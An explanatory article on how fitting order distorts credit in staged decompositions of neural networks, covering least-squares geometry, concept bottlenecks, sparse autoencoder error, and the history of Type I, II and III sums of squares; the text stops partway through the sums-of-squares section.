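# How Fitting Order Distorts Attributions in Staged Decompositions of Neural Networks

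## Why the order of fitting changes the credit

A staged decomposition explains a neural network by fitting components one after another, each to what the earlier ones left unexplained. It typically begins with components that people understand, such as labelled concepts, and ends with a remainder that nobody has interpreted. Each component's credit is the share of the network's internal variation that it accounts for. When two components overlap, their shares depend on which was fitted first, so two components with exactly the same relation to the network can receive 90% and 10% of the credit. This follows from the arithmetic of least squares, and statisticians knew about it long before anyone tried to interpret a neural network.

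A network transforms its input layer by layer, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each input. A concept is a variable that people can name and label, such as a patient's age or the presence of a ruler in a photograph of a skin lesion. To relate concepts to activations, an analyst needs an auditing dataset. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for finding the concepts that medical-imaging networks rely on, defines this as a set of examples that were held out of training and carry labels for the concepts and the outcome. The analyst runs these examples through the network, records the activations, and measures how much of their variation the labels can reproduce.

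### Fitting as projection

Least squares can be described geometrically. One neuron's outputs on n inputs, with their mean subtracted, form a vector y in n-dimensional space. The labels of one concept on the same inputs, centred in the same way, form another vector x. Least squares fitting finds the coefficient β that minimizes the squared length of y − βx, so βx is the point on the line through x nearest to y. This point is the projection of y onto the line, and the residual, y − βx, is perpendicular to the line. With several concepts, the weighted sums of their vectors form a plane or a larger flat space, and the fit is again the point in it nearest to y.

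The fit and the residual are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared length of y equals the squared length of the fit plus that of the residual. The explained variance, R², is the squared length of the fit divided by that of y. For a complete layer, the analyst sums each of these two squared lengths over all neurons before dividing.

In the same picture, the correlation of two centred variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Orthogonal variables have arrows at 90 degrees and zero correlation. At any other angle, part of one arrow lies along the other, so a fit that uses only one variable will also pick up some of the other's contribution.

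### Credit in sequence

Suppose the components enter one at a time. The sequential credit of a component is the explained variance that it adds on entry:

credit = R²(earlier terms plus this one) − R²(earlier terms)

Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024), in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, call this difference the lift; statisticians call the same allocation the Type I sum of squares. The lifts add up to the full model's R² in every order, because each intermediate R² is added once and subtracted once. The total therefore can't show that another order would have divided the credit differently. In a small synthetic example from the paper, three features together reach an R² of 0.92, and the first two have a correlation of 0.7. Feature 1's lift is 0.81 when it enters first and 0.23 when it enters after feature 2.

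A component's unique credit, the credit it receives when fitted last, is the drop in R² when it is removed and the rest are refitted. Wuensch (2013), in a set of teaching notes titled *Multiple R2 and Partial Correlation/Regression Coefficients*, calculates this for student ratings of 50 university courses. Five variables together explain 0.755 of the variance in the overall quality of the lectures. Without the instructor's teaching skill, they explain 0.572, so teaching skill has a unique credit of 0.183. The unique credits of all five variables sum to only 0.275. The other 0.480, nearly two thirds of what the model explains, is shared credit, which several variables could each account for. A staged fit divides this shared credit among the variables according to the order in which they are fitted.

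### Two overlapping components

The smallest case shows exactly how much is at stake. Let the target y and two components x₁ and x₂ all have mean 0 and variance 1. Write r₁ and r₂ for the components' correlations with the target and ρ for their correlation with each other. The joint fit is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and its residual must be orthogonal to both components. That requirement gives two equations:

β₁ + ρβ₂ = r₁

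ρβ₁ + β₂ = r₂

Their solution is β₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂)/(1 − ρ²) and β₂ = (r₂ − ρr₁)/(1 − ρ²). The explained variance equals the covariance of the fit with the target, β₁r₁ + β₂r₂, and substituting the two coefficients yields

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂ρ)/(1 − ρ²)

Wuensch reads this as the sum of the two separate R² values after a correction for redundancy. If x₁ enters first, it earns r₁². Subtracting that from the total leaves the credit of x₂:

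credit of x₂ after x₁ = (r₂ − ρr₁)²/(1 − ρ²)

The term ρr₁ is the correlation with the target that x₂ would have merely by resembling x₁. Only the departure from it earns anything.

When r₁ = r₂ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.8, the two components are 37 degrees apart in the geometric picture, and the target is about 46 degrees from each. The total R² is (0.49 + 0.49 − 0.784)/0.36 = 0.544. The component fitted first gets credit for 0.490, and the other gets credit for 0.054. Reversing the order reverses this 90-to-10 split, although nothing in the data distinguishes the two components.

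When two components correlate equally with the target, the first one's share of the total is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the components. This share doesn't depend on how strongly they correlate with the target. If ρ is 0.5, the split is 75 to 25, and as ρ approaches 1, the first component's share approaches 100%. Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021) illustrate this limit in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* with two features of an investment process, either of which alone delivers the full performance. Sequential attribution assigns all of the performance to whichever feature comes first and none to the other.

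When components overlap, one can sometimes get more credit by entering last. Wuensch points out that removing shared variance from a predictor can raise its correlation with the target, if the removed part was unrelated to the target. For example, if r₁ = 0.7, r₂ = 0 and ρ = 0.5, x₂ gets no credit when it enters first but 0.163 when it enters last, because it cancels a part of x₁ that is unrelated to the target. In interpretability, overlapping components usually explain some of the same variance, and the first to enter gets the credit for it, but in general the correlations determine which position gives a component more credit.

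When ρ = 0, the formula becomes r₁² + r₂², and the components are credited with r₁² and r₂² in either order. Bell and colleagues show that the same holds for any number of features if they are uncorrelated in both the training and the test data. A designed experiment can make them uncorrelated. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) takes prompts with three variables and averages a language model's activations over a full grid of their values. The method splits each activation into an overall mean, a part for each variable alone, a part for each pair, and a three-way remainder. On a complete grid, every value of one variable occurs equally often with every value of the others, so these parts are pairwise orthogonal and the order of fitting has no effect. Datasets of patients or photographs are seldom balanced in this way.

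### Joint refitting and frozen stages

So far the order has changed only how the credit is divided. Whether it also changes the total depends on what happens to the earlier coefficients when the method adds a new component.

Under joint refitting, the analyst re-estimates all coefficients at each stage, or at least at the last one. The final fit is then the projection of the target onto the span of all the components, so the total R² and the final residual don't depend on the order of fitting. The formulas above assume joint refitting.

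Many staged procedures instead freeze each part after fitting it, and fit the next part to the residual alone. After x₁ has entered with coefficient r₁, the residual has covariance r₂ − ρr₁ with x₂, and fitting x₂ to it explains only (r₂ − ρr₁)², without the division by 1 − ρ². In the example with two equal components, this reduces the second stage's credit from 0.054 to 0.020 and the total from 0.544 to 0.510. The loss arises because part of x₂ lies along x₁, so adding x₂ also changes the fit along x₁, and the frozen coefficient of x₁ cannot adjust to compensate.

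The frozen total is the same in both orders when the correlations r₁ and r₂ are equal, but otherwise the total depends on the order too. The table uses r₁ = 0.7, r₂ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.8.

| Procedure | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ | Total R² | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint refit, x₁ first | 0.490 | 0.004 | 0.494 | 0.506 |
| Joint refit, x₂ first | 0.134 | 0.360 | 0.494 | 0.506 |
| Frozen stages, x₁ first | 0.490 | 0.002 | 0.492 | 0.508 |
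| Frozen stages, x₂ first | 0.048 | 0.360 | 0.408 | 0.592 |

In the last row, the unexplained share is 0.592, compared with 0.506 for the joint fit. An analyst who treated 0.592 as the share the components cannot explain would overstate that share by about a sixth.

Dixon (2021), in *Biases from Non-Simultaneous Regression with Correlated Covariates*, derived the general result for a problem in astronomy. Some analyses first correct the brightness of supernovae for light-curve shape and colour, then fit the remainder to host-galaxy mass. For standardised components with correlation ρ and true slopes β₁ and β₂, the frozen procedure returns β₁ + ρβ₂ for the first slope and β₂(1 − ρ²) for the second. The first slope absorbs part of the second effect, and the second slope is too small. The variance of the final residual is β₂²ρ²(1 − ρ²) higher than in a joint fit. (Dixon's printed formula has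 β₂ where the slopes require β₂².) In five supernova samples, the correlation between light-curve shape and host mass ranged from −0.25 to −0.37. Dixon estimated from simulations that the true mass effect was 1.11 to 2.07 times the frozen estimate, depending on the sample. *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables* (2018) finds that a similar two-step procedure, common in accounting and finance research, biases both coefficients and standard errors.

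The analyst can correct the total by also regressing x₂ on x₁ before the second stage and using only the residual of x₂. Wuensch's notes show that the slope of residual on residual equals the slope from the joint regression. In the example with two equal components, this correction restores the total of 0.544 but does not change the 90 to 10 split, which also occurs under joint refitting.

### Where the overlap comes from

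Components of a neural network can overlap for three different reasons, and a measure that removes one kind of overlap may leave the others in place.

Concepts can be correlated in the auditing dataset, as age is with income, or a scanner setting with the hospital that chose it. Rane and colleagues note that correlated variables share variance that no method can attribute uniquely to one of them. Their experiments also show that this overlap belongs to the dataset and need not reflect anything in the network. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without any microscope artifact, then audited the same classifier on a series of datasets into which they had inserted the artifact, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. They used a linear probe, which tests one concept at a time by predicting it from the activations. The artifact's score rose with the correlation, until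 it made up as much as 12% of the total score over all concepts and outcome classes. In simulated images, where the researchers knew which concepts had no influence, they also computed each concept's separate R², which is its credit when fitted first. For the irrelevant concepts, this R² grew by a factor of 8 to 16 as their correlation with a relevant concept rose from 0 to 0.6.

Overlap can also sit in the network's own geometry. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, describe a model in which an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

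h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

A layer that represents more features than it has dimensions cannot make all their directions orthogonal, so some must overlap. A readout along one direction then also picks up active features whose directions overlap with it. In the projection picture, the arrows are now the feature directions w, and the target is the activation for a single input. The same formulas apply, with cosines in place of correlations. The order of fitting can therefore change how credit is split between two features even if they are statistically independent in the data.

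*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives an example of five features in two dimensions whose directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions have a cosine of −0.81. If only one feature is active, a least-squares fit along a neighbour's direction captures about 10% of the activation's squared length, and a fit along one of the two farther directions captures 65%. Real layers have many more dimensions, and the number of directions that can keep all their pairwise overlaps below a fixed small bound grows exponentially with the dimension, so any one pair may overlap only slightly. But a dictionary of features contains many pairs, and a procedure that selects directions in sequence has to handle all the features active at once.

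*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses one such procedure. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, plus an error. The version in this paper picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and then picks the direction that best matches the residual. Each new residual is orthogonal to the direction just chosen but not necessarily to earlier ones, so this is a case of frozen stages, and the algorithm chooses their order separately for each input.

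The remaining kind of overlap arises when two parts of an explanation are flexible enough to represent the same function. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, studies models that add a linear term Xβ, which people can read, to the output of a deep network, which they cannot. If the network also receives the variables in X, it can learn linear effects of its own. Rügamer calls the linear part identified only if no nonzero shift ξ satisfies

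linear part + network part = (linear part − ξ) + (network part + ξ)

with both versions reachable by the model and equal in loss. Without further constraints such shifts exist. Suppose the true effect of a variable is 5x. The model can put 5x in the linear term and nothing in the network, or 2x in one and 3x in the other, and its predictions are identical. Training gives no reason to prefer either.

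When such a model is fitted in stages, its two parts behave like the two interchangeable investment features. The linear term gets credit for every linear effect if it is fitted first, but a sufficiently flexible network fitted first captures both the linear and nonlinear effects, leaving nothing for the linear term to explain. Balancing the data doesn't help, because the overlap comes from giving both parts the same variable. It would remain even if all the concepts in the dataset were uncorrelated with one another.

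### Order effects and sampling noise

More data reduces statistical uncertainty but does not remove the effect of fitting order. In the example with two equal components, the standard error of the first component's credit is roughly 0.71/√n for normally distributed variables, which is 0.07 with 100 labelled inputs and 0.007 with 10,000. The gap between its credit when fitted first and when fitted last is 0.436 at both sample sizes. Dixon makes the corresponding point about slopes. More observations reduce the uncertainty of a joint fit, but they do not remove the bias from frozen stages, because that bias is in the expected value.

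Bell and colleagues state the weights and covariances that produced their synthetic data, so their results can be checked directly. From 50 training and 50 test examples, they found a credit of 0.81 for feature 1 when it entered first and 0.23 when it entered after feature 2. Calculating the credits from the stated weights and covariances, as if the sample were unlimited, gives 0.83 and 0.20. The order of fitting therefore changed the credit by about 0.6, much more than the 0.02 to 0.03 due to sampling noise.

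Correlation between components also increases sampling noise, so noise and order effects are easy to confuse. Wuensch warns that when the other predictors can almost reproduce a variable, its partial statistics tend to vary wildly from sample to sample. A larger auditing dataset remedies this problem. The usual checks for noise, however, reveal little about the effect of order. An analyst who repeats the same staged fit on a thousand resamples of the inputs never varies the order, and may get a narrow interval around 0.490 for a component that would have received 0.054 in the other position. Repeating the fit on the same data with the order reversed shows the difference.

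## Interpretability methods that fit one part first and leave the rest

Several current interpretability methods fit their parts in a fixed order, so their published figures show only one possible division of credit between those parts. Some start with labelled concepts, others with the separate effects of single variables or with a learned dictionary, and one starts with a linear prediction of each activation from the previous one. In most of these methods, the later part could reproduce much of what the earlier part explains, so it would receive a much larger share of the credit if it were fitted first.

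### Concept bottlenecks and staged additive models

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. One function maps the input to concept scores, and another, linear in the original version, predicts the outcome from those scores alone. There is therefore no credit to divide between the concepts and a remainder. But a fixed list of concepts rarely captures everything useful for prediction, so later designs add a second channel. Ismail and colleagues did this for generative models in 2024. Their unlabelled channel carries the information that the labelled concepts miss, and a training penalty pushes its vectors towards being orthogonal to the concept vectors.

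To build a post-hoc concept bottleneck, the analyst computes concept scores from an existing network's embedding, the activation just before its output, and fits a linear predictor of the outcome to those scores. A hybrid version from 2022 then freezes this predictor, trains a second one on the full embedding, and adds the two outputs. If the concept scores and both predictors are linear in the embedding, the second predictor can reproduce the first, so the concepts' unique credit is zero even if they predict the outcome well on their own.

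Staged additive models apply the same plan to tabular data. They first fit each variable's separate effect (its main effect), then the interactions between variables, and finally a black-box model for whatever is left. The reported split across these three stages for Autocompboost, an automated machine-learning system from 2021, was 53.6%, 28.6% and 17.9%.

In models of this kind, the order can matter even when the input variables are uncorrelated. Suppose two independent yes-or-no variables are each yes half the time, and the outcome is 1 when both are yes and 0 otherwise. The best fit with main effects alone explains two thirds of the variance, and a black box fitted afterwards explains the other third. A decision tree fitted first explains all of the variance and leaves none for the main effects. As in Rügamer's semi-structured networks, balancing the data cannot remove this kind of overlap.

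### Steerling-8B: labelled concepts before unlabelled ones

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a concept bottleneck with a second channel into Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. An automatic annotator marked which of 33,732 concepts occur in each passage of the training text. The model also has 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which have no labels and acquire their meaning during training.

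For each token (a word or a piece of one), the network computes a vector h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model would send h straight to its output layer. Steerling-8B sends a sum of three parts instead:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where ε = h − k̂ − û

The known part k̂ and the unknown part û both come from h. Two small networks, called heads, read h and give every concept an activation between 0 and 1, written kᵢ for the known concepts and uⱼ for the unknown ones. Each concept also has a learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, and the parts are weighted sums of these vectors:

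k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ and û = Σ uⱼUⱼ

The output layer is linear. The score of a candidate token y, called its logit, is therefore a sum of three terms, where W_y is the output layer's vector for that token:

logit of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

The order enters through the training losses. There are four of them, with equal weights. The first is the usual language-modelling loss, which in this model measures how well it fills in masked tokens. The second trains the known head on the labels. A label marks a concept as present somewhere in a passage without giving its position, so the loss combines the activations of the masked tokens into the probability that at least one of them expresses the concept:

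probability for the passage = 1 − Π(1 − k at each masked token)

Two tokens with activations of 0.5 yield 0.75, for example. The loss then compares this probability with the label.

The third loss puts the known concepts in front. It adds up the vectors of the concepts that the labels mark as present, subtracts this sum from h, and gives the unknown head the difference as its target:

target for û = h − Σ (label of i)·Kᵢ

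The unknown head minimizes its squared distance from this target. All parts of the model train at the same time, so the known concepts come first only in that the unknown head's target depends on them. The developers also block the gradient of this loss everywhere except in the unknown head, so the known part never adjusts to what the unknown part has learned, as in any fit that freezes earlier stages.

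Unlike a least-squares residual, this target can still correlate with the known part, because the concept vectors come from the language-modelling loss and the labels, and their sum need not be the projection of h onto anything. The fourth loss, the independence loss, penalizes such a correlation. It takes the centred values of k̂ and û over the masked tokens of a batch, as matrices Φ and Ψ, and computes

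independence loss = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(m − 1))

where d is the length of h and m is the number of masked tokens. The numerator adds up the squares of all the covariances between a coordinate of k̂ and a coordinate of û, apart from a scale factor. During pretraining its gradient again reaches only the unknown head. If both parts carry the same information, the unknown part has to give it up and the known part keeps it.

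The third and fourth losses can conflict because, when the target correlates with the known part, û cannot both match the target exactly and have zero covariance with k̂. Whatever û fails to represent ends up in ε. In mid-training, a further run on 150 billion tokens, the developers added a second independence term for the covariance between ε and k̂, and gave each of the two terms half the original weight.

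### What "concept contribution" measures

Madsen and colleagues summarize the decomposition in a metric called concept contribution, which they average over predictions on held-out text:

concept contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

| After | Concept contribution | Independence loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.851 | 1.907 |
| Mid-training | 0.876 | 1.546 |
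| Instruction tuning | 0.893 | 2.863 |

The metric counts the contributions of both known and unknown concepts, so the final value of 0.893 does not mean that known concepts account for 89% of each prediction. If the known, unknown and ε terms of a logit are 4, 5 and 1, the metric is 0.9. If they are 1, 8 and 1, it is still 0.9, although the share from known concepts has fallen from 40% to 10%. Because the metric uses absolute values, it can also rise when large terms partly cancel. Terms of 12, −3 and 1 produce the same logit of 10, but the metric rises to 0.94.

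One of the developers' small-scale experiments shows how much concept contribution depends on the unlabelled part. To save memory, they compressed the matrix of unknown concept vectors to rank 256. Concept contribution was about 0.90 with the full matrix and about 0.80 with the compressed one, although the quality of the known concept vectors was identical. The last row of the table gives another reason for caution, because instruction tuning raised concept contribution to its highest value but the independence loss nearly doubled, which means that the known and unknown parts overlapped more.

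The decomposition of the logit is exact but not unique. Because ε is defined as the difference, h̄ equals h outside training whatever the heads compute, so content can move between the parts without changing any logit, as in Rügamer's models. The division depends on the training losses, and other training choices can change it. In one version, the developers replaced the predicted known concepts with the true labels half the time throughout training, and in another they phased the replacement out. The two versions did equally well on the language measures, but the content of their known parts was quite different. When another language model rated how well the concept vectors matched their labels, on a scale from 1 to 5, the first version scored about 3.7 and the second about 2.6.

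Madsen and colleagues also trained a version without the residual, ε. With no third term left, its concept contribution was 1.0 by construction. Its validation loss stayed higher throughout training, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. They therefore kept ε. The experiment shows that the model needs something its heads cannot represent, even though ε accounts for a small share of the metric.

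None of the seven tested design choices reverses the order. Reversing it would mean fitting the unknown head to h itself and the known concepts to the remainder. The unknown head has three times as many concept vectors and is not constrained by labels, so it would probably absorb some of the content that now counts as known. How much it would absorb is an open question, and the published metric would not measure it.

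### Sparse autoencoders and their error

To use a sparse autoencoder, the analyst first trains a dictionary on the activations, without labels. The residual is the reconstruction error, e(h) = h − ĥ, where ĥ is the reconstruction. Researchers often call this error dark matter. In 2024, Engels and colleagues studied how much of it a second stage could recover. They fitted a linear regression from the activation to the error for publicly available dictionaries of different sizes, according to the review by Shi and colleagues. On held-out data, the R² averaged over coordinates was between 0.15 and 0.72, and it was lower for larger dictionaries. This average gives all coordinates equal weight although their variances differ, so it is not a share of the total error variance. A separate regression predicted the squared length of the error with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95.

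In this procedure, the dictionary must be fitted before the regression. The regression takes the complete activation h as input, so if it were fitted first, it could simply copy h and leave the dictionary nothing to explain. The order also determines what the unpredictable part of the error h − ĥ means. A linear regression on h can predict the h term exactly, so the "nonlinear error" in these studies is the part of the autoencoder's output ĥ that is nonlinear in h, with the sign reversed. It need not consist of nonlinear features that the network contains and the dictionary missed.

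Engels and colleagues found differences between the two parts. New dictionaries trained on each left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linearly predictable part and 59% in the rest. Removing either part from the activation raised the language model's loss in proportion to that part's length. The total error shrinks slowly as dictionaries grow. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, the fitted unexplained share was 0.186 + 2.708·D^(−0.317) for a dictionary of D directions, or about 31% for 16,000 directions and 22% for a million. The constant of 0.186 is an extrapolation beyond the measured dictionary sizes, and it may not apply to other ways of building a dictionary.

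The amount of dark matter also depends on the text used to train the first stage. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using only medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). Their dictionaries explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose dictionaries of the same capacity. The linearly predictable part of the error also shrank, leaving a smaller and more purely nonlinear residual. Because the language models were the same in both cases, sparse directions may still be able to capture content that a general-purpose dictionary leaves in a large residual.

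Circuit tracing, which follows a prediction through a network along paths between features, represents the residual as explicit "error nodes". Shi and colleagues discuss a report on an 18-layer model in which a dictionary spanning all layers replaces parts of the computation. Weighted by strength, 61% of the paths from input to output avoid every error node, compared with 37% when each layer has its own dictionary and the total size is the same. These percentages are shares of path strength and cannot be compared with shares of activation variance. Marks and colleagues (2025) found that a circuit's performance collapsed when they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. The residual therefore accounts for behaviour that the named features do not.

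### One direction that dominates the variance

A single direction can make explained variance nearly perfect. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of ten language models. In such layers, a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens, so the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, carried between 70% and 99.9% of the total variance.

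If w is the variance share of this direction, the unexplained share of the whole activation is a weighted average:

unexplained in total = w × (unexplained along the direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

The autoencoders reconstructed the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model from Alibaba, the share of variance outside the dominant direction, 1 − w, is only about 0.11%. The autoencoder missed 33.0% of that share, or 0.04% of the total variance, so the standard score was 99.96%. In the other models, the autoencoders also left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

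Delisle and Tan propose to fit the dominant direction first. They project it out of the activations, train the autoencoder on the rest, and add the direction back to the reconstruction. In Qwen-2.5-7B this reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9%. From their figures one can work out approximately what each component earns in either position:

| Order for Qwen-2.5-7B | Credit of the dominant direction | Credit of the autoencoder | Unexplained |
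|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder first | under 0.001% | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Dominant direction first | 99.89% | 0.09% | 0.02% |

The autoencoder's share of the credit falls from almost all to less than a thousandth, although its retrained dictionary is better at the remaining task. This happens because the autoencoder is flexible enough to represent the dominant direction too. Correlations between parts of the activation are not the cause, since the dominant direction is uncorrelated with the other principal components.

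The way the dictionary divides credit among its features is also unstable. The dominant direction can be reproduced by a single feature or by several partly aligned features whose other components cancel. The autoencoders in this study keep the 64 strongest features for each input and do not penalize their size, so both solutions can have the same training loss. Different random starting points therefore produce different sets of features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the language model's loss rose when they removed each one. In five models with a strong dominant direction, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another training run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

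Adding a penalty on the size of the feature activations raised the proportion of matched top features in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Many different dictionaries therefore reconstruct almost equally well, and the penalty determined which of them was learned. Fitting the dominant direction first had a similar effect, raising the matched proportion in the affected models from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%.

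The size of the effect depends on the model and the choice of tokens. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first token of each text, the dominant direction's share dropped from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The distortion was much milder for Gemma Scope 2, a published collection of dictionaries, where the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the overall unexplained share. Earlier evidence also suggests that variance is a poor guide to importance. In a 2024 case reported by Shi and colleagues, one dictionary used 593 features for the direction with the highest variance, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two. Changing that direction had no effect on the output after the first position.

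### A linear forecast before the dictionary

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many steps, so each layer produces a sequence of activations. Much of each activation can be predicted from the previous one. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) fit this predictable part first and leave the rest to a sparse autoencoder. They recorded one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points of a 50-step run. For each of the five transitions between these points, they fitted a separate linear regression at each of 64 image positions to predict the activation from the previous recorded one. They then fixed these regressions and trained the sparse autoencoder on the first activation together with the five regression residuals.

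Given the true previous activation, the forecast alone explains 0.666 of the variance at the five later points. Adding the residuals that the sparse code reconstructs raises this to 0.762. The code is credited second, so it gets the increase of 0.096, which is 29% of the variance the forecast left unexplained. Yeung and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on the raw sequences, extracted the residuals implied by its reconstruction, and added them to the same forecast, which brought the total to 0.721. The forecast is credited first with 0.666 in both cases, so this comparison changes how the dictionary was trained but not the order of credit.

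The sparse code looks far more important when it is fitted alone. The autoencoder trained on raw sequences reconstructs 0.581 of the variance of the activations without a forecast. This does not exactly reverse the fitting order, because the forecast had access to the true previous activation and the code did not, but it suggests that the dictionary and the forecast explain much of the same variance. Fitting the dictionary first and then the forecast to its error would measure this overlap directly, but none of the six types of autoencoder that the researchers define for Stable Diffusion does this. The choice of forecast also matters. Copying the previous activation explains 0.574 of the variance, so using this cruder forecast as the first stage would have left more for the dictionary to explain.

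Yeung and colleagues prove that their staging amounts to a choice of error measure. The residuals are an invertible linear transformation of the original sequence, so they keep all of its information. Training on them with squared error is equivalent to training on the raw activations a with the error

(a − â)ᵀM(a − â), where M = LᵀΣ⁻²L

Here â is the reconstruction, L subtracts the forecast from each activation to leave a residual, and Σ rescales the residuals. The dictionary can still represent everything it could before, but the loss now penalizes errors in the residuals rather than in the activations themselves. As expected, the staged version explains less of the raw activations than the unstaged one (0.467 against 0.581) and more of the residuals (0.311 against 0.185).

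Staging also changes the features. In the staged dictionary, 64% of them concentrate at least three fifths of their effect on a single transition, compared with 4% in the unstaged one. To test whether this helps show when something enters an image, the researchers switched the text prompt at a known step of generation, for instance from a cat to a tiger, and tried to infer the step from the five features that had changed most. The staged dictionary identified the step in 60% of 1,160 cases despite its lower explained variance, while the unstaged dictionary was right in 25%, which is the rate of guessing.

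## The statisticians' dispute over Type I, II and III sums of squares

Statisticians met the problem of fitting order in the 1920s and 1930s, when they began to divide the variation in experimental results among several treatments, and they still disagree about it. Software offers three standard solutions, called Type I, Type II and Type III. Despite their similar names, they compute different quantities, because each compares different averages of the same data. One factor can therefore receive three different amounts of credit without any error in the arithmetic.

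### Two factors with unequal counts

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) divides the variation in an outcome among factors, which are variables with a few separate levels, such as treated and untreated. Two factors, A and B, form a table with one cell per combination of levels. A factor's main effect is the difference in outcome between its levels, averaged in some way over the levels of the other factor. The factors interact if the effect of A depends on the level of B. ANOVA measures credit as a sum of squares, which equals R², the share of variance explained, times the outcome's total squared deviation from its mean.

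The factors are orthogonal when every cell has the same number of observations, as on a complete grid of prompts, but unequal counts usually make them correlated. The next table has 20 observations, and the outcome is the same for every observation in a cell.

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 8 observations, mean 0 | 2 observations, mean 10 |
| a2 | 2 observations, mean 0 | 8 observations, mean 10 |

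Only B affects the outcome. Every observation is 5 away from the overall mean of 5, so the total sum of squares is 20 × 5² = 500. But row a1 averages 2 and row a2 averages 8, because most observations in a2 are also in b2. If A enters first, it gets 20 × 3² = 180 and B gets the other 320. If B enters first, it gets all 500. The correlation between the factors is 0.6, and its square, 36%, is A's share of the total when A enters first.

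Unequal counts can also hide an effect. Hector, von Felten and Schmid (2010), in *Analysis of variance with unbalanced data*, analyse invented data on the heights of 11 plants. The treatment is the removal of neighbouring plants, and the other factor is initial size. Removal raises the average height by 17.5 among small plants and by 13.25 among large ones. But four of the six untreated plants started large, compared with two of the five treated plants, so the raw averages of the two groups differ by only 3.6. The treatment's sum of squares is 35.3 (p = 0.58) if it enters first and 590.2 (p = 0.051) if it enters after initial size.

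### From Fisher's tables to the SAS labels

Ronald Fisher's 1925 textbook, *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, made the ANOVA table a standard tool. Hector and colleagues describe Fisher's sums of squares as sequential, but the order of terms made no difference in balanced experiments. In 1934 Frank Yates published several methods for unequal counts. Smith and Cribbie (2014), in *Factorial ANOVA with unbalanced data*, match the unadjusted method of fitting constants with Type I, the adjusted version with Type II, and the weighted squares of means with Type III. According to LaMotte (2017), in *Yates's MWSM SS in the General Linear Model*, Yates presented the weighted squares of means only as an efficient way to estimate a variance, although statisticians later treated it as the gold standard for two-factor tables.

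Overall and Spiegel took up the choice for psychologists in 1969, and Smith and Cribbie list them among those who mildly preferred the third method to the second. Computers made the choice harder to avoid. In 1973 Francis ran one unbalanced two-factor data set through four standard programs and got different results. In 1976 the software company SAS released a commercial package whose linear-model procedure introduced Type III. LaMotte (2024) recounts in *Essential Properties of Type III\* Methods* that the procedure's developer, James Goodnight, advertised one major advantage, which was that the hypotheses Type III tests do not depend on the number of observations in each cell. Goodnight also hoped that the types could be merged if statisticians ever agreed on what they wanted to test.

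Statisticians disagreed, but many programs made Type III their default. *Types of Sums of Squares*, a set of notes for users of a brain-imaging package, lists SAS, SPSS and Minitab among them, while R and Genstat report sequential (Type I) sums. The statistician Bill Venables and several colleagues advised the makers of S-PLUS against adding Type III. In *Exegeses on Linear Models*, Venables (2000) complains that the company added it anyway because the US Food and Drug Administration required it.

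### Three hypotheses for one table

The types differ most clearly when the factors interact. In the next table, A has no effect at b1 and an effect of 10 at b2.

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 8 observations, mean 0 | 2 observations, mean 10 |
| a2 | 5 observations, mean 0 | 5 observations, mean 20 |

Write m₁₁ for the true mean of cell a1b1, m₁₂ for that of a1b2, and so on. Each type tests whether A has an effect, but "no effect" means something different each time:

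Type I, A first: (8m₁₁ + 2m₁₂)/10 = (5m₂₁ + 5m₂₂)/10

Type II: (40/13)(m₂₁ − m₁₁) + (10/7)(m₂₂ − m₁₂) = 0

Type III: (m₁₁ + m₁₂)/2 = (m₂₁ + m₂₂)/2

Type I compares the raw row averages, 2 and 10. Part of this difference of 8 arises because half of row a2's observations are in the high-scoring column b2, compared with a fifth of row a1's. The sum of squares is 320.

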